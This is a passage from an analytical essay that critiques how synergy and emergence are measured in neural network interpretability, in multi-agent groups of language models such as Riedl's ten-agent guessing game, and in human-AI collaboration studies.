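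Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to decide whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. A plausible algorithm computes one bit for whether each pair matches, then compares the two bits. To test whether a part of the network holds the first bit, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, one where the first pair matches and one where it doesn't, and copies that part's activity from the second run into the first. If the part holds the bit, the network's answer should flip. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

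Measuring synergy cannot replace the swap test, which checks whether the network uses these particular bits. The two bits have 1 bit of synergy about the answer, but so does any other pair of variables whose XOR gives the answer.

A network might not store a variable in particular neurons, so before the swap researchers apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-describes a layer's activity. Most use linear maps, which assume that the network stores each variable along certain directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two.

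The same problem appeared in tests on language models, where the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right answer, "Mary". With sufficiently flexible maps, untrained models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The smallest trained Pythia models also fitted the algorithm, even though they cannot do the task.

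Flexible re-description is also a problem for information measures. The interaction among three bits is no longer irreducible once their parity is listed as an element, and a sufficiently complicated re-description of a network could do the same to any interaction. In both cases the analyst has to limit which descriptions count before the test can favour one of them. Allowing only linear maps is one such limit, but there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as the Pythia models trained for longer, which suggests penalising complex maps. They know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

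## Groups of models, and people with models

The same measures apply when each element is a whole language model or a person. The parts are easier to choose because agents have obvious boundaries, but it is harder to tell whether the members of a group are working together or only reacting to the same signals.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten agents on a guessing game that other researchers had designed for people. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The only feedback after each round is whether the total was too high or too low. The agents aren't told how many others are playing or what the others guessed.

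Binary search, the obvious strategy, fails if every agent guesses the middle of the remaining range in the same way. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. They then guess 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, and find that 13 is too low and 14 is too high. Ten identical guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 137, seven agents have to guess 14 while three guess 13, so they must settle into different roles without talking to one another.

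All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. Riedl tried three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The plain version explained the game and recommended binary search. The persona version also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer from Serbia. The third version kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three versions.

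### Was there synergy?

Riedl described each agent by the gap between its guess and one-tenth of the target, and used the group's total error as the macro variable V. He then calculated Ψ, the information V provides about its own next value minus the sum of the information each agent separately provides about that value. For the pairwise test, he used I_min to calculate how much synergistic information each pair of agents provides about its own next guesses, and took the median over the group's 45 pairs.

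Short games make false synergy likely. Riedl reduced each variable to two categories, so a pair has four possible present states and four possible next ones. By the textbook approximation, a pair guessing at random would show 0.32 bits of false information over 20 steps. To counter this, he added 0.5 to the count of every possible combination before estimating probabilities, and removed any steady trend from each agent's guesses. He then shuffled the rounds in blocks of two and subtracted the median score of the shuffled games from the real score.

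The corrected Ψ was above zero under all three instructions (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for plain, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for persona and 0.02 for the third). This shows that Ψ was higher than in the shuffled games, but Ψ itself may not have been positive. Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit when V has two categories, yet the largest corrected value was 4.88, so the shuffled score for that group must have been far below zero. Only 3.5% of individual groups differed significantly from their own shuffled games, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, and the strong result appears only when Riedl pools hundreds of groups.

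The pairwise test gave a clearer result in single groups, about 32% of which were significant. However, its verdict on the three instructions depends on how Riedl processed the data:

| Pairwise synergy above the shuffled games (p-value) | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about the others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, steady trend removed | highly significant | highly significant | 0.099 |
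| Three categories, steady trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Three categories, simulated binary search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

In the last row, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only do binary search. He considers this the stricter test, which is reasonable because these agents react to the feedback without coordinating. Only the third instruction passes it. But the other two rows point the opposite way, and a p-value of 0.025 in one of several analyses is weak evidence.

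According to the paper's appendix, Riedl shuffled the games by moving all ten agents' guesses together, which also removes each agent's tendency to stay similar from one guess to the next. Two agents that changed their guesses slowly could therefore score above the shuffled games without ever affecting each other.

### Stability and success

The third instruction had a much clearer effect on what Riedl calls stability. To measure it, he calculated how much information three agents jointly have about the group's next error, took the median over all 120 triplets, and divided the median by the entropy of the error. Stability was indistinguishable from zero under the plain and persona instructions and well above zero under the third (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). Because Riedl assigned the instructions at random, they must have caused the difference.

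But three agents with the same information would also score highly on stability, so a high score does not establish synergy. Under the third instruction, triplets predicted the error no better than their best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with the group's overall behaviour, which made their information largely redundant.

Failing groups play longer, so they have more time to develop synergy. To test whether synergy helps groups succeed, Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, and weighted the results to compensate for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl's explanation is that redundancy keeps agents working towards the same goal while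 synergy lets them contribute different things.

This is plausible but much less certain than the result on stability, because Riedl randomised the instructions but not the synergy. An analysis of whether the third version of the instructions improved success by raising synergy just missed significance (p = 0.053). He also reports the interaction only for GPT-4.1. In three of the four other models he tried, groups succeeded more often with personas alone than with the third version. Qwen3 groups succeeded 51% of the time with plain instructions, 71% with personas alone and 58% with the third version. Qwen3 agents tended to reason in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were reconsidering it.

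### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas want their criterion, synergistic information about the outcome, to apply to every claim of emergence in AI. At present, "synergy" means interactions between attention heads in one field, the gain from combining agents in another, and the benefit of AI assistance in a third.

They contrast their criterion with the best-known use of "emergent" in AI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. This definition compares models of different sizes and does not involve parts and wholes.

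Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps can come from how answers are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores on all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match can jump while the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right independently. If larger models raise the accuracy per token from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

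Not everyone accepts that this explains the jumps away. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. A model that learns the format of a multiple-choice test may give every option a higher probability, including the correct one, without getting better at telling them apart. The paper finds, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where changing the metric does not remove the jump.

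Riedl and Rosas say that their criterion does not depend on how performance is scored, but this is true only after the analyst has fixed the target. The score is often the target, so all-or-nothing scoring can create synergy, just as it can create a jump. Suppose two agents each answer half of a question, and each has an even chance of being right. If the examiner marks the halves separately, the target is two separate bits, and Griffith and Koch's rule gives zero synergy. If the examiner gives credit only when both halves are right, the target is an AND gate, and the same rule gives 0.5 bits.

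The choice of redundancy rule also matters. Riedl and Rosas associate division of labour with unique information and co-creation with synergy, but the MMI rule cannot distinguish these two ways of working. If two specialists each know a different bit of a two-bit answer, the rule counts 1 bit as redundancy and 1 bit as synergy, leaving no unique information.

Riedl and Rosas answer critics who think simpler measures are enough by saying that PID need not replace those measures, because its main use is to clarify what each one captures. They say much the same about the O-information, which is easier to compute but can't be interpreted without distinguishing synergy from redundancy. Other methods, such as causal abstraction, can show that an interaction exists or find a macro variable, but don't classify the information either carries about a target. Another objection is that attention heads,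 groups of agents and human-AI pairs have little in common. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ and propose testing predictions to settle the matter. One prediction is that people who are good at inferring what others think will write prompts that activate a model's synergistic core more strongly.

These are fair replies, but a shared vocabulary does not settle disputes when the rules behind it give different answers. Their reporting checklist is more useful. Researchers who follow it state their parts, target, timescale and redundancy rule, try an alternative for most of these, and say what their comparison data preserve and destroy. A second redundancy rule that can give a different answer from the first would reveal the problem with the two specialists.

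### People working with AI

Many studies of people and AI define synergy by performance. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) say a pair has synergy if its joint decisions are more accurate than those of either partner alone. This kind of synergy is uncommon. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone.

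Riedl and Rosas instead argue for synergy in the information sense, using *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), a study in which 667 people solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. These gains are relative to people working alone, so they do not show synergy in Campagner and colleagues' sense.

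Riedl and Rosas call the person H, the AI A and the outcome Y. They try to rule out the three other PID pieces and attribute what remains to synergy:

- *Unique human information.* Skill at solving problems alone and skill at solving them with AI are statistically distinct. Since distinct skills could still draw on the same information, the argument rests on people improving even on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.
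- *Unique AI information.* This cannot exceed I(A;Y), which Riedl and Rosas take to be about zero on questions the AI could not solve alone. People still improved on these questions (β = 0.80, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01).
- *Redundancy.* Under MMI, redundancy cannot exceed what the person knows alone, which approaches zero on the hardest questions. People went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest.

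As further evidence, they report that people who are better at understanding others' perspectives do better with AI but not alone.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "could not solve" to "has no information". Suppose H and A record whether each partner got the question right alone. On questions that both got wrong, H and A are constant, so even together they carry no information about Y, however often the pair succeeds. The pair's improvement is a real gain in accuracy, but it is not part of I(H,A;Y), so it cannot be synergy.

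If A is instead everything the AI writes, A varies, and even a wrong answer can be informative. When four options are equally likely and the AI always picks a wrong one, its answer rules out that option, which provides log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. Its explanation may also contain the right formula. A person who notices the formula and finishes the calculation has used the AI's unique information.

The other evidence doesn't close this gap. People have fewer wrong answers to correct on easy questions, which may explain much of the difference between easy and hard ones. Benefiting from a source can take skill even without synergy, since a reference book is useless to someone who cannot find the right page. Riedl and Rosas mention that the study also estimated a PID directly and found positive synergy. That is better evidence in principle, because it measures the information in the whole, but they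 don't give the value or the variables used.

### Does elicited knowledge count?

Riedl and Rosas argue that even if the AI only helps people remember things they already knew, this is synergy by definition, because the information appears only when the person and the AI interact.

The definition does not support this in every case. Suppose the AI answers every question with "check your units", and this reminds someone of a formula. A is then a constant, and adding a constant to H cannot add information, so there is no synergy however H is defined. If H is what the person knows, the formula was already in H and is unique human information. If H is only the answers the person gave alone, the formula came from a source that the analyst left out.

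Knowledge the AI elicits from a person does qualify as joint information when the outcome depends on combining it with something specific the AI said, as when the AI names the relevant law of physics and the person supplies the numbers. An experimenter could separate the two cases by giving some participants a generic prompt and a second attempt instead of an AI. If they improved as much as the participants who used the AI, the content of the AI's answers would have contributed nothing. Riedl and Rosas describe no such control. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to buy the AI, but a claim about joint information depends on it.

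### When to evaluate the group

A group needs its own evaluation when its members' separate scores do not predict how it performs. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this by having people, AI models and person-model pairs answer the same 396 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B when each worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points more accurate when each worked with a person. Someone comparing the two models' solo scores would therefore greatly overestimate the difference to users. Even a formula that used both partners' solo accuracy on each question predicted the pair's accuracy only moderately (correlations of 0.55 and 0.63, depending on whether people first tried the question themselves).

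A person and a model need testing as a pair as much when the pair loses information as when it gains information through synergy. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, partly because they left out details when they described the problem.

The way the partners work together also matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people learned whether their answers had been right, and with negative synergy when they did not. Campagner and colleagues found that people may stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are, which removes one way a pair can outperform the AI alone. The unit to evaluate is therefore the person, the AI and their procedure together.

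Every agent in Riedl's experiment was the same model, GPT-4.1, so testing the model alone could not have revealed that one instruction would make groups stable and another would not. An evaluator interested in stability has to run the group. But an analyst who wants to explain the group's error may need to look only at pairs, because triplets added almost nothing. Riedl does not claim that ten agents do better than one, and a single agent allowed to guess the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds.
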